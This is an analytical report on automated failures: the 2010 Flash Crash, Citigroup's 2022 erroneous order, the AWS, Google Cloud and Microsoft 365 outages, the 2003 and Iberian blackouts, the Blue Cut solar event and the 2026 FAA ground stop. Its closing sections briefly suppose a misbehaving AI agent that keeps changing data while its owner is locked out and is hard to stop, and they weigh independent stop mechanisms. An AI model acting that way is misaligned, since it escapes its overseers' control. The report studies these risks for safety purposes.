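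The trading after the pause is better evidence for CME's side. The algorithm sold its other 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, at about 6,700 a minute. That was more than twice its rate before the pause, yet prices kept rising rapidly. The order was probably dangerous only because buyers were already scarce and the fast traders' reselling had inflated the volume. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, took a similar view in *Crash Cart* (2010), writing that there was "no one culprit".

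Academic researchers still disagree about how much the order, the fast traders and the shortage of buyers each contributed to the crash. Records of completed trades can't settle the question, because they leave out the offers to buy that traders withdrew. The crash fits Perrow's account of complex, tightly coupled systems.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Knight's router and the fund's algorithm sent orders without a person approving each one. At Citigroup, a trader had to confirm the order and did so.

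According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Final Notice* (2024), a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index, instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA and another UK regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the company a total of about £62 million.

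The field that normally showed the order's value should have made the mistake obvious, but its price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The trader could override most of them with one click, and did so without reading the rest. One warning came from a check on the order's total value, but without the price feed it could only report that the value "cannot be found". The trader then clicked OK on a final box that showed the value of the orders still going ahead as about $196 billion.

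The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) helps explain this behaviour. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a similar warning and only later realised that something was wrong with the order. The trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of data and price-limit issues. People who often see a warning for no good reason tend to stop reading it. Citigroup's internal auditors also reported in 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for their overrides.

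The controls that the trader couldn't override worked much better. Limits on the size of individual orders blocked $248 billion of the basket, and Citigroup's trading system rejected another $7 billion. The system then began to sell the remaining $189 billion in small pieces scheduled over the rest of the day, and suspended many of the orders when they hit other limits. By the time the trader cancelled the rest, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and would lose $48 million. The slow schedule lengthened the time to harm, so Citigroup had sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion after 14 minutes.

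A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the $444 billion order before any of it reached the market. Citigroup's New York desk introduced such a limit in 2013, but the European desk had none. The New York limit was $4 billion in 2022, and Citigroup set the same limit for Europe after the error. That would still let through an order nearly 70 times as large as the trader intended.

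The FCA's timeline shows that the Citigroup trader took about 10 minutes to notice the problem, then less than four to identify and stop it. Orders began to execute at 8:56:40. At 9:07 the trader looked at a different screen, expecting it to show that Citigroup stood to gain from rising prices on about $1.1 billion of shares. Instead, it showed a growing $800 million position that would lose money if prices rose. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

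The teams responsible for monitoring orders did not notice the problem in time. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it, which usually watched clients' orders, failed to escalate 284 alerts about large orders. While prices fell, the desk's staff phoned other desks and read newswires to find out why. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

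Citigroup had also allowed some of its limits to weaken. During the market turmoil of March 2020, staff raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5 to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed the change until after the error. According to the PRA, traders using a separate quoting system made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to its maximum order size in just over a year without the required approval. They didn't know they needed it.

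Another Citigroup incident, in May 2021, was closer to Knight's. Staff had asked for the removal of some duplicate checks, and a software bug also switched off the control that stopped repeated orders. The system later generated about 600 orders a second in one stock, and more than a million in total before staff cancelled them. An outside exchange noticed the problem first, because the disabled control could no longer trigger an alert.

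### Totals, alerts and speed

Knight and Citigroup both had limits on individual orders but no enforced limit on the total. An order can look acceptable on its own while being one of millions. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, the fund intended to sell $4.1 billion, so a limit on the total would have helped only if it had been lower than that. A minimum price or a cap on contracts sold per minute would have been more useful. Similarly, an AI agent could stay within its spending limit and still do damage by trading too fast in a market with few buyers.

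Both firms also generated alerts that nobody took responsibility for. Knight's emails went to people who had no reason to think they were urgent, and Citigroup's alerts went to a desk that was covering for another. The staff's summary of the Flash Crash mentions no neglected alert, and the five-second pause didn't depend on anyone reading an alert.

The speed of automated trading made human intervention almost useless during the worst of the Flash Crash and very costly at Knight. Citigroup's order executed slowly enough for a person to stop it, and the loss would have been smaller if someone had noticed the error sooner.

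An AI agent in the Citigroup trader's place could have read all 711 warnings in seconds and might have flagged a $196 billion order. But it could also have relied on the faulty value field, as the trader did, and repeated the mistake on every order until the price feed came back.

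## Operators' incident reports on automated failures in the cloud

When a cloud service fails, the company that runs it usually investigates itself. Its engineers know the system better than any outsider, and they can publish quickly. AWS's large outage of October 2025 ended on the 20th, and AWS had published its account by the 24th, according to a message on a mailing list run by ICANN (2025), the body that coordinates internet names. By comparison, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority took two years to publish its findings on Citigroup.

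These reports are limited because the operator also decides what to disclose. AWS promises a public summary only for failures with broad and significant customer impact, such as when a large share of control-plane requests fail. The summary covers the scope of the failure, the contributing factors and the planned changes. AWS doesn't promise to describe warnings that its staff missed, which is the kind of detail the SEC could obtain from Knight. Microsoft (2026) disclaims any warranty for the information in its report on the November 2026 outage. So these reports are good evidence of how failures happen but weaker evidence of the operator's own conduct. Like the financial investigations, they can't show how often automation fails.

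The automation in all three outages below was conventional, although for Microsoft this rests partly on the company's own statements.

### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells to customers and uses to run many of its own services. Late on 19 October, DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia disappeared from the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to look up the numerical address behind a name. Without that entry, programs couldn't open new connections to the database.

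According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software updates frequently to add capacity and route around broken machines. One program, the Planner, writes a plan that lists the machines each address should point to, and another, the Enactor, applies it. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so that one can carry on if another fails.

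Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the one already in force, but it doesn't check again. On 19 October one copy of the Enactor, called A here, was unusually slow, while another, B, ran normally. The plan numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Enactor A | Enactor B | Plan behind the main address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, and starts | Idle | 99 |
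| 2 | Gets stuck retrying other addresses | Starts on plan 110 | 99 |
| 3 | Still stuck | Applies plan 110 to every address | 110 |
| 4 | Reaches the main address and replaces plan 110 with plan 100 | Starts deleting very old plans | 100 |
| 5 | Continues | Deletes plan 100 | None |

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Deleting plan 100 removed every numerical address from the record. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

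A had checked its plan, and B had correctly identified plan 100 as out of date. This resembles Leveson's chemical reactor example, where the software also did what its programmers had specified. The system lacked a constraint, such as a rule against deleting a plan that is in use. The protection had to be built into the software because updates were so frequent and the damage was immediate. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide, and said it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before switching them on again.

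The engineers took 50 minutes to trace the outage to DNS. At 1:15 a.m., temporary fixes restored some internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored all the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure, but the wider disruption lasted another 12 hours.

### Why repairing the record did not end the outage

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, uses management software that holds a "lease" on each physical machine. To keep a lease, the software has to check the machine every few minutes, and the check depends on DynamoDB. During the DynamoDB outage the leases gradually expired, and EC2 can't start a new virtual server on a machine without one. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them. Each failure added another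 attempt to the queue.

Waiting doesn't help, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the software can process 1,000 lease requests a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. If 20,000 requests arrive at once, the software completes 5,000 in time. The other 15,000 expire, and 15,000 new requests join the queue behind them. The software then spends 15 minutes at full speed processing expired requests, and by the time it reaches the new ones, they have expired too. If an engineer instead empties the queue and admits 4,000 requests at a time, all 20,000 are completed in 20 minutes.

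Computer scientists use the term *metastable failure* for an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. A feedback loop, here the repeated attempts, sustains the overload until somebody reduces the load or breaks the loop. This can mean turning away legitimate work, which an operator under pressure to restore service may be reluctant to do.

AWS had no established procedure for this failure. After trying several other measures, the engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the management servers, which emptied their queues. All the leases had been restored by 5:28. By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so many new virtual servers started without a working network connection until 10:36.

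AWS's network load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, use automatic health checks to take broken equipment out of service. These checks then began to fail on healthy equipment because the network settings had not arrived. Equipment dropped out, passed the next check, and returned. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which delayed its checks and set off automatic failovers (switches to backup capacity) that took still more working equipment out of service.

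Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 a.m. and turned off the automatic failovers at 9:36, nearly three hours after the first alarm. This brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. They left the failovers off until 2:09 p.m., so for four and a half hours a genuine failure would not have triggered one. Turning them off was probably the right choice, but a person had to decide to accept that risk.

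As a remedy, AWS plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Knight lacked a similar limit on its total positions.

Another automatic repair backfired. Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, replaces a machine when its credentials expire. Credentials expired during the outage, but EC2 couldn't supply new machines, so some customers' systems got stuck partway through the replacement. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after it says the event ended.

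Virtual servers already running stayed healthy throughout. A customer with enough servers and no need for DynamoDB might have noticed little. But customers who needed extra servers for the Monday morning rush couldn't get them. A control-plane failure often takes longer to harm customers than the sudden loss of running servers, but it begins to harm them as their needs change.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

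Google had a worldwide outage even though it had released new software gradually. Companies usually release software this way so that a fault shows up in one region before it reaches the others.

The fault was in Service Control, which checks requests to Google's cloud services against policies such as customers' usage quotas. According to extracts from Google's incident report on Willison's blog (2025), Google released a new version region by region. But the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the release, so the gradual release did not test that code.

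At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields went into the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so the system copied the change to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use data that wasn't there and crashed. Whenever it restarted, it read the same fields and crashed again. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), which reproduces Google's status updates, lists the incident as starting at 10:51 a.m. and lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes.

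Google said the code lacked two protections. It could not handle a blank field without crashing, and it had no feature flag, a switch that lets a company turn on new code for a few users at a time. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* (2025) reports Google's view that a flag would have let it catch the problem in staging, before customers saw it. The flag would have helped only if someone had also tried a policy with blank fields while the feature was on for those few users. Otherwise Google would have turned the feature on everywhere, and the first bad policy would have caused the same crash. Releasing policy data gradually, as Google already did with code, would have protected better, although quotas would then differ between regions for a while.

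According to BestHub's summary of Google's report, restarting Service Control caused a further problem because the restarting tasks overloaded Spanner, the database that held the policies. Google hadn't built in the usual remedy, randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before trying again and waits longer after every failure. BestHub is a secondary source, but its explanation fits what happens when many programs start at once and all need the same data.

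As at AWS, much of what was already running kept working. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* reports that existing streaming and infrastructure resources could largely keep serving users, while customers struggled to inspect, change or enlarge them. The outage matters for AI agents mainly because the triggering action was small. The reach of an agent with permission to edit a quota policy would depend on how far and how quickly the system copies its edits. An administrator can't see that from the permission's name, so the agent might appear to have a minor administrative job.

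### Microsoft 365, 12–14 November 2026

Microsoft's outage is the clearest case of a safeguard spreading the failure it was meant to contain. It mainly affected Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, for 23 hours and 50 minutes from 16:20 UTC on 12 November. Microsoft declared the incident resolved on 14 November.

The fault was in the gateway servers, which connect users to Microsoft's services. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, Microsoft began releasing a fix for these servers in July. Under some loads, a defect in the fix made tasks queue for the same shared resource until the server stopped responding. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft missed the defect in load tests because it tested mainly older machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect was less severe.

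Microsoft has two separate gateway systems so that services can move from one to the other. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, Teams, its chat and meeting service, switched automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online used, a move Microsoft considers routine. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was already out of service. About 15 hours later, as American traffic peaked, some of the gateway's servers began to fail. The system redirected their traffic to the remaining servers, and in less than two hours more than 80 per cent of them all had stopped responding.

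Redirecting traffic from a failed server to the others normally works well. Suppose a gateway has 100 servers, each able to handle 90 requests a second, and receives 6,000 requests a second, so that each server handles 60. If one fails, each of the others takes on less than one extra request a second, and no user notices.

If 14 servers are now taken out of service and traffic rises by 20 per cent, the remaining 86 each handle about 84 requests a second, which is still within their limit. But if 30 of them are newer machines with a hidden defect that makes them stop responding at 80 requests a second, the system sends their traffic to the other 56. Each of those then receives about 129 requests a second, so they fail as well. If the system had left the traffic where it was, about 65 per cent of requests would have got through. If it had spread the traffic but refused requests above each server's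 limit, which engineers call load shedding, 70 per cent would have got through. Apart from the 14 per cent, these figures are invented, but they show how a rule that works for one failed server can turn the loss of a third of the service into the loss of all of it.

Microsoft had also divided the gateway into thousands of units, with barriers meant to stop a failure from spreading between units or regions. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who first explained the outage, said the barriers failed because of "a separate issue" that he didn't describe. That is a serious gap in his account, because the barriers determined whether the outage would be regional or global.

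#### Why recovery took so long

By 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, Microsoft had worked out that it was short of servers, not facing a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft's tools for going back to a previous version, the usual remedy for a bad update, could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old code. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to service. The update was working on part of the capacity by 07:20 UTC on the 13th, 15 hours after the outage began.

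Restored servers failed again because all the waiting traffic reached them at once. In the example above, the gateway needs 80 working servers at once to handle 7,200 requests a second, even without a backlog, so a single server that returns early is overwhelmed. The engineers therefore worked on very large blocks of servers, sometimes more than half a region at a time. The overload behaved much like a metastable failure, except that the original defect remained until the engineers removed it. iTnews also reports that Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for such a broad failure.

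Engineers also had difficulty responding to the outage. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* relays a Reuters report on internal memos, in which an executive wrote that engineers had exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats. They struggled to form a clear picture because diagnostic information was scattered across several systems. Bainbridge's point that operators need an up-to-date picture before they take over applies to a company with thousands of engineers as well as to a lone control-room operator.

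The outage delayed email, but Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost. Messages waited in queues, and Microsoft extended the period for retrying them from 24 to 48 hours. Other effects were harder to reverse. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that hospitals in Britain cancelled some operations and that the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer.

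#### Was AI involved?

In a statement on X quoted by IBTimes Australia, Microsoft described "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". According to El Cronista's account of the final report, Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools. If that denial covers AI tools in general, it excludes both an AI agent moving the traffic and an AI coding tool writing the faulty fix. A denial limited to AI agents would leave the second possibility open. Microsoft sells AI tools and had a clear interest in denying their involvement, but the published sequence of events can be explained without an AI agent.

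Other parts of Microsoft's account also changed. Microsoft first said on X that a network capacity upgrade had caused the outage, but Lamanna later attributed it to the July fix. He attributed the missing 14 per cent to an unrelated issue the day before, while Microsoft's final report attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. Both explanations for the reduced capacity may be true, because faulty servers often wait for maintenance. Still, the changes show why a first explanation published while engineers are investigating deserves less weight than the final one.

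### Good local rules and dependent repairs

Deleting old plans, copying quotas everywhere and moving traffic away from dead servers are all sensible rules that presumably work many times a day. Each led to an outage because it acted on local information, such as the age of a plan or the health of one server, but affected a whole region or the whole world. This makes it hard to judge an automated action from the action alone. B's deletion of plan 100 differed from its earlier clean-ups only because plan 100 was in use.

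An AI agent might do better here, because it could check what was using a plan before deleting it, even if no programmer had thought to require this. But the result could go out of date before the deletion, as A's check did. An agent that reasons for 30 seconds between checking and acting leaves more time for the system to change than ordinary software does. The reliable fix, for agents and ordinary software alike, is to have the system check and delete in one indivisible step, refusing the deletion if the plan is in use.

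Operators take longer to intervene when their repair tools depend on the system that failed. During the AWS outage, many customers couldn't sign in to the console they use to manage their resources, and some sign-in failures occurred in regions outside Northern Virginia. Customers couldn't open support cases either. AWS's support site had switched to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate users because a system that supplied account information was returning invalid responses. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but hadn't planned for invalid responses.

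Microsoft was luckier, although its engineers coordinated their work over Teams, one of the services affected by the outage. Teams could move off the faulty gateway, and chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. If Teams had failed along with email, the engineers would have needed another way to talk.

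The same dependence could make a misbehaving AI agent harder to stop. To cut off an agent by revoking its credentials, a company needs to be able to sign in and needs a working control plane. Both can fail in an outage that the agent might have caused, or made worse by repeating failed requests. If the agent already holds valid credentials, it might keep changing data while its owner is locked out. An independent way to stop it is therefore worth having, such as credentials that expire after a few minutes unless someone renews them. But an outage can then also stop work that should have continued, as Redshift's trouble with expired credentials shows.

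In response to its Outlook outage, Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide up the gateway's capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Business Today reports that the company is also working on load shedding and wants AI agents to help engineers analyse system health data. If the agents only read data and suggest causes, this is a fairly cautious use, and it directly addresses the scattered diagnostics.

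Microsoft has a related but riskier goal of deploying urgent security fixes safely worldwide within an hour of detection. An earlier fix took five or six days. Faster deployment could prevent a great deal of harm when attackers are already using a vulnerability. But the defect behind the November outage also arrived in a fix, and it stayed hidden for more than three months. An hour is long enough to catch a fix that crashes servers immediately, but it wouldn't have been long enough to catch that defect, and a faster release would have put it on every server sooner.

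## Official investigations of failures in power grids and air traffic control

After a large blackout, investigators can check a company's account against instrument records. Instruments at substations and power plants record voltage, current and frequency, and neighbouring grids record the same disturbance. If a utility gives the wrong time for the loss of a power line, that time will not match its neighbours' records.

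European rules also set a severity threshold for investigating blackouts. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal met it, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*. The drawback of official investigations is that they are slow. The final reports on the three grid failures below took between seven and eleven months, while AWS explained its 2025 outage in four days.

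All three grid failures involved conventional automation and no AI agent. In the fourth case, the grounding of US flights in November 2026, officials ruled out an AI tool as the cause within hours but are still investigating what happened.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

About 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power on 14 August 2003. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), some waited four days for power to return, and the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

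The trouble began at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Its control room relied on software that compared readings from the grid with preset limits and sounded an alarm when something changed. Shortly after 14:14 this software stalled while processing one alarm, and new readings piled up behind it. Nothing warned the operators that the alarms had stopped, so they took the silence to mean the grid was healthy.

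At 14:41 the main server failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered pages to the IT staff, who didn't tell the operators. By 15:08 the IT staff had restarted the main server, and its startup checks showed every program running, but the alarm program was still frozen. Like the valve signal at Three Mile Island, the checks didn't quite measure what people needed to know.

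MISO, which coordinated the grid across several utilities, should also have seen the danger. Its software assessed the whole region every five minutes. That afternoon an analyst switched off the automatic runs to correct a data error, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. After a colleague noticed, another data error kept the software from working properly until 16:04.

| Time | Event |
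|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third major line disconnects |
| 15:46 | FirstEnergy and its neighbours have begun to realise that the grid is in danger |
| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis-Star line disconnects, and the cascade begins |
| 16:08:59 | Lines and generators start to disconnect much faster |
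| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have shut down |

After the 15:05 failure, FirstEnergy's operators had somewhere between 41 and 61 minutes to avert the cascade. Operators are supposed to keep a grid able to survive the loss of any one line or generator, and FirstEnergy's no longer could. Neighbouring companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators trusted their out-of-date screens and discounted the calls. By 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and the task force thought even this might have come too late. Elsewhere it treats 16:05:57 as the last moment at which anyone could have averted the cascade.

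No operator cut the 1,500 MW. The decision would have been hard, because an operator who blacks out part of Cleveland to prevent a larger blackout can't easily prove that the larger one would have happened. But the blackout eventually cut off 61,800 MW. If every lost megawatt does equal harm, cutting 1,500 MW would have been worthwhile even with a 1 in 40 chance of preventing the rest.

After 16:05:57, protective relays determined how fast the failure spread. The relays on many of the lines divided the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result usually means a fault. Suppose a relay trips below 100 ohms. The line normally runs at 200,000 volts and 1,000 amps, which gives 200 ohms. If other lines fail, this one might carry 2,000 amps at 180,000 volts. The relay then calculates 90 ohms and disconnects a line that has no fault, and the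 power moves to other lines.

Most of the relays that did this were slow backups, set to detect faults far beyond the end of their own line and therefore the most likely to register a fault where there was none. The task force concluded that these relays widened and sped up the cascade. But relays also protected lines and generators from physical damage, and the 16:10:45 separation kept the collapse from spreading further south and west. Making relays less sensitive would therefore have created other dangers.

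An AI agent could have helped during the slow phase. FirstEnergy's system generally continued to collect accurate readings after the alarms stopped, so an agent that read them directly might have noticed the first line failure within a minute, though one that relied on alarms would have known no more than the operators did. The 1,500 MW cut could have waited a few minutes for a person's approval, so the agent wouldn't have needed authority to act alone. Once the cascade began, it moved too fast for a person or for an agent that takes 30 seconds to reason. Researchers can test AI operators on simulated grids, but they can't tell from the 2003 records how one would have performed.

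### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The voltage was too low in Ohio but rose too high in Spain and Portugal, where equipment that disconnected to prevent damage pushed it higher.

Lightly loaded power lines tend to raise the voltage. Power plants can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. When such a plant disconnects, the grid loses that absorption and the lines carry less power, both of which can raise the voltage. But plants have to disconnect above some voltage or their equipment may burn out.

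In a hypothetical grid, five plants disconnect at 435, 436, 438, 440 and 441 kilovolts (kV), and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2 kV. If the voltage peaks at 434 kV, all five stay connected. If it reaches 435 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 437 kV, which disconnects the second. The voltage then rises to 439 kV, which disconnects the third, and to 441 kV, which disconnects the last two. One extra kilovolt therefore disconnects all five plants, although each follows a sensible rule.

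The real collapse took less than 90 seconds. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the grid operators' calculations that morning had shown that the system could survive the loss of any single part. The first generators disconnected at 12:32. More than 700 MW of solar power disconnected in a single event in the Badajoz region, followed within two seconds by nearly 1,000 MW across five provinces. Once the voltage passed about 435 kV, each disconnection led to more. The links to Morocco and France then failed, and the blackout was complete by 12:33:29. Automatic load shedding had begun, but it couldn't stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation, but it can make high voltage worse by reducing the load on the lines.

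A 49-member panel of grid operators and regulators, led by experts from two operators that the blackout in Spain and Portugal hadn't affected, wrote the final report. In its summary, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, blames a combination of factors, including oscillations, poor control of voltage and reactive power, and the rapid loss of generators in Spain. None of the listed causes involves an AI agent. Power was back throughout Portugal shortly after midnight and throughout Spain by 04:00.

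People still disagree about who was responsible. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, but that the government and some experts denied these policies had left the grid vulnerable. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The two issues overlap, because whether a solar plant helps control voltage depends partly on what the rules require of it.

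The term "voltage control" also doesn't show who was at fault. It could be the grid operator, the plant owners or the regulators who wrote the rules, and the panel assigned no blame, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). ENTSO-E's members are grid operators, so they have a stake in who is blamed. The finding that high voltage drove the collapse is better supported, because a Spanish government committee reported separately in June 2025 and its chronology also begins with unstable voltage, according to WattClarity's *News Release on the blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* (2025).

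Even with legal backing and thousands of instruments, the panel couldn't quickly explain everything about the Iberian blackout. The panel's 262-page report of October 2025 set out the events but didn't analyse their root causes, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Power Peak Digest reports that some of the early generator losses were still unexplained at that stage.

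### The Blue Cut fire, 16 August 2016

In Spain and Portugal, each disconnection made the next more likely. In a common-mode failure, the machines needn't affect one another at all.

A large solar plant has many inverters, each converting a small part of the direct current from its panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a group of major power lines in Southern California. At 11:45 it caused a short circuit on one of them, which the line's protection cleared in about 42 milliseconds, as designed. Solar output still fell by 1,178 MW, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, although no solar plant lost its connection to the grid.

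NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes the loss of solar generation to three inverter responses. The best-known part of the event, in which inverters misread the grid's frequency and shut down, accounts for about 700 MW, a little over half of the loss. Inverters producing about 450 MW paused because they were set to do so when the voltage dropped. Inverters producing about 100 MW shut down because of excess current, which the manufacturers had not yet explained.

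The grid's true frequency never fell below 59.867 cycles a second, but the inverters misread it because they judged frequency from a very short stretch of the electrical wave. One cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 cycles a second and 17.5 milliseconds at 57. A short circuit can shift the wave abruptly, and a shift of less than one millisecond is enough to make a 60-cycle wave look like a 57-cycle one. The inverters would shut down if the frequency seemed to be 57 or lower for 10 milliseconds.

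Investigators could confirm this because instruments at nearby substations had recorded the wave. Manufacturers played the recordings into their inverters, and one model measured a frequency very close to its shutdown setting.

The setting came from a misunderstanding of a NERC standard, which listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 cycles a second. NERC's task force thought this should mean that equipment was allowed to disconnect at that frequency, but manufacturers had read it as an order to disconnect. Like the programmers of Leveson's chemical reactor, they built what they thought the specification required.

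The agreed remedy was to make the inverters wait five seconds before shutting down for low frequency, so that a brief distortion has time to pass. The pauses at low voltage were harder to change. One manufacturer said about 40 per cent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business.

The event could have been worse. NERC's simulations showed that a single fault could expose about 7,200 MW of solar inverters in the region to voltages low enough to make them pause. Grid operators keep spare generation to cover the largest single loss they expect, such as one big power station. Thousands of small inverters with the same settings can together exceed that reserve. Similarly, 1,000 AI agents that each control 1 MW of batteries could together switch 1,000 MW if they all run on the same model and misread the same event.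 A rule that applies only above a certain size, as some of NERC's do, might not cover any of these agents.

The problem also continued after the first warning. The grid companies counted seven more such events between September 2016 and May 2017. In March 2024, another fault led to the loss of 1,046 MW from 28 solar and wind units, an average of 37 MW each, according to WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*.

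### The US ground stop, 13 November 2026

Unlike a power grid, air traffic control has a safe way to pause. When radar data and radio links became unreliable on 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country. More than 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and they landed safely.

The ground stop was still disruptive, lasting from 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern Time. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, affecting more than 1.5 million passengers, according to Travel Noire, though not all of the cancellations were due to the ground stop.

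The cause appears to have been routine maintenance. L3Harris, the contractor that owns and runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing copper lines with fibre at remote sites. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports testimony by the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, that a technician tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and returned on 13 November. A fault in the main fibre line interfered with the router's configuration. The technician went ahead anyway, and the resulting traffic on a backup line overwhelmed parts of the network.

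The old equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Most modern equipment would easily handle that rate of 200 to 250 a second, but it disrupted 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft between airports. Those centres were using Cisco routers made in 2001 and due for replacement in 2006, according to The Straits Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding*. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced a router three weeks earlier. The FAA also turned off broadcasting on the routers at both sites and on about 60 similar routers.

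#### Who was at fault?

The organisations involved give conflicting accounts, and each has something to lose. Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, called the failure "our vendor's error" and said L3Harris had set up an audio router in a way that made messages circulate repeatedly. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the move from copper to fibre, and says it asked the manufacturer for a software change.

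Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's maker, Juniper, said it had received no such request. It said its routers "did not fail", according to The Vanguard USA. Cisco's own analysis found that the two types can work together if the installer integrates them properly, and that L3Harris prolonged the disruption by detecting it late, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

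Cisco and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both have products to defend. Duffy agrees with Cisco that the two types are compatible, but he isn't neutral either. He oversees the FAA, which helps test new equipment, and he wants $50 billion from Congress to modernise air traffic control, partly to replace the network that L3Harris runs. He has accepted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. On 2 December he asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and audit the FAA's oversight. Bedford's sequence of events is plausible but preliminary until the inspector general reports.

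#### Was AI involved?

The FAA had recently introduced SMART, an AI tool for air traffic controllers, and reporters asked that evening whether it had contributed to the ground stop. Duffy replied that there was "no possible way" (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). He explained that SMART only makes recommendations to controllers and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process their radar data. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said that investigators had found no evidence of AI interference, although their work wasn't finished.

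Duffy's reason is stronger than a simple denial, because a tool can't change a system it can't reach. But he was describing SMART's connections to radar systems, and the failure began in the telecommunications network. A complete answer would also say whether SMART sent any traffic over that network. There is no evidence that it did, and the router installation is enough to explain the flood of messages.

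### Evidence of an agent's part in a failure

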